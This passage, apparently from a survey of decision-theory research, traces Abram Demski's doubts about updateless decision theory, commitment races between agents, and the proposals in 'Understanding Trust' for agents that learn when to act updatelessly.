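Demski had published doubts about his own approach in June 2019, a few months before the exchange with Kosoy. In *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, he argues that thinking longer is a kind of updating, so an agent that aims to be fully updateless should choose its policy before it has thought much. It would then depend on an inductor's unreliable early beliefs. At a minimum, those beliefs would have to be good enough for the agent to realise how bad they are and put off the decision, and nobody had found a way to ensure this.

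His other worry is about agents that deal with each other. Deciding early works well against an opponent that waits and then responds as best it can. In the number-writing game, the human writes 9 and leaves the agent with 1, which Soares and Fallenstein compare to a "first mover advantage". The agent could try to get this advantage by settling on 9 before it simulates anyone. But if both players do this, the numbers add up to 18 and neither gets anything.

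*Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* explains that a player in a bargaining game who waits to learn the other's demand can no longer influence that demand with a commitment of its own. Each player therefore has a reason to commit first and ignore what the other is likely to do. This is often called a commitment race, and Demski describes it as "a race to make the most uninformed decision". Choosing policies also makes the players' task harder, because a policy has to cover many possible situations and they have less time to choose it.

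A single agent can avoid the race with itself because all its decisions can follow from one set of early beliefs, but separate agents have no such common starting point. Demski compares them to people trying to agree on fair rules from behind a veil of ignorance, where nobody knows their own position in society. If each person has set aside what they know, they can't check that the others are behind the same veil.

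Slepnev replied in the comments that multiplayer games have no best player, because the best strategy depends on who else is playing. He thought UDT solved part of the problem and that the way to solve more of it was to find simple test cases like ASP. Demski wanted an agent that could reason about other agents the same way it reasons about everything else, not a strategy that beats everyone. He also thought agents should be able to coordinate better than existing theories allowed.

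In most accounts, players reach a stable outcome by learning from repeated play, real or imagined. To learn from imagined play, an agent has to update on the results of its own calculations, which logical updatelessness rules out. Demski still thought it wise to be updateless about ordinary observations, but he was uncomfortable treating observations and calculations so differently because he doubted that there was a clean division between them.

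He suggested that agents might solve this problem by learning to be updateless. They would learn from experience when to act as though they hadn't updated, instead of relying on their initial beliefs. He later described an example to Kosoy, an agent that discovers through practice that it should sometimes decide early. He was unsure whether learning to be updateless would help agents coordinate, but he thought that veils based on what each agent had learned were more likely to match.

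### Demski's view in 2025

*Understanding Trust* develops this suggestion but does not solve the problem. Demski and colleagues call the starting beliefs of an agent with limited computing time "terrible", and they want such an agent to act as if it had updated whenever that would benefit it.

They illustrate the aim with a counterfactual mugging in which Omega asks for $10 if a coin lands heads, and pays $100 if it lands tails and the agent would have paid on heads. The coin may be biased, and the agent first sees some practice flips, which play the same role as the second bit in *Doubts about Updatelessness*. If Omega holds the flips fixed, the agent should use them to estimate the bias, and pay only if the probability of heads is below 10/11. If Omega doesn't hold them fixed, the agent should ignore them and always pay.

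The same argument suggests that an agent in ASP has a reason not to update on the prediction, because what it would do on finding a full box affects how likely the box is to be full. It can still update on calculations whose results don't depend on its policy in this way.

Demski and colleagues don't yet know how to build an agent that reasons this way about its own calculations. UDT chooses a response to each possible observation, but it isn't clear what counts as an observation when an agent merely thinks for longer. They propose treating the agent's complete set of beliefs as the observation. But a sentence that lists all the probabilities an inductor has assigned is much longer than any sentence it has assigned a probability to, so the inductor has no probability for ending up with those beliefs. Sam Eisenstat has modified logical induction to avoid this problem. Demski and colleagues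 conjecture that a version of UDT would then work if the inductor's beliefs met some further conditions. Demski and Soto produced an earlier version in 2023, but *Understanding Trust* calls it "not a very good one".
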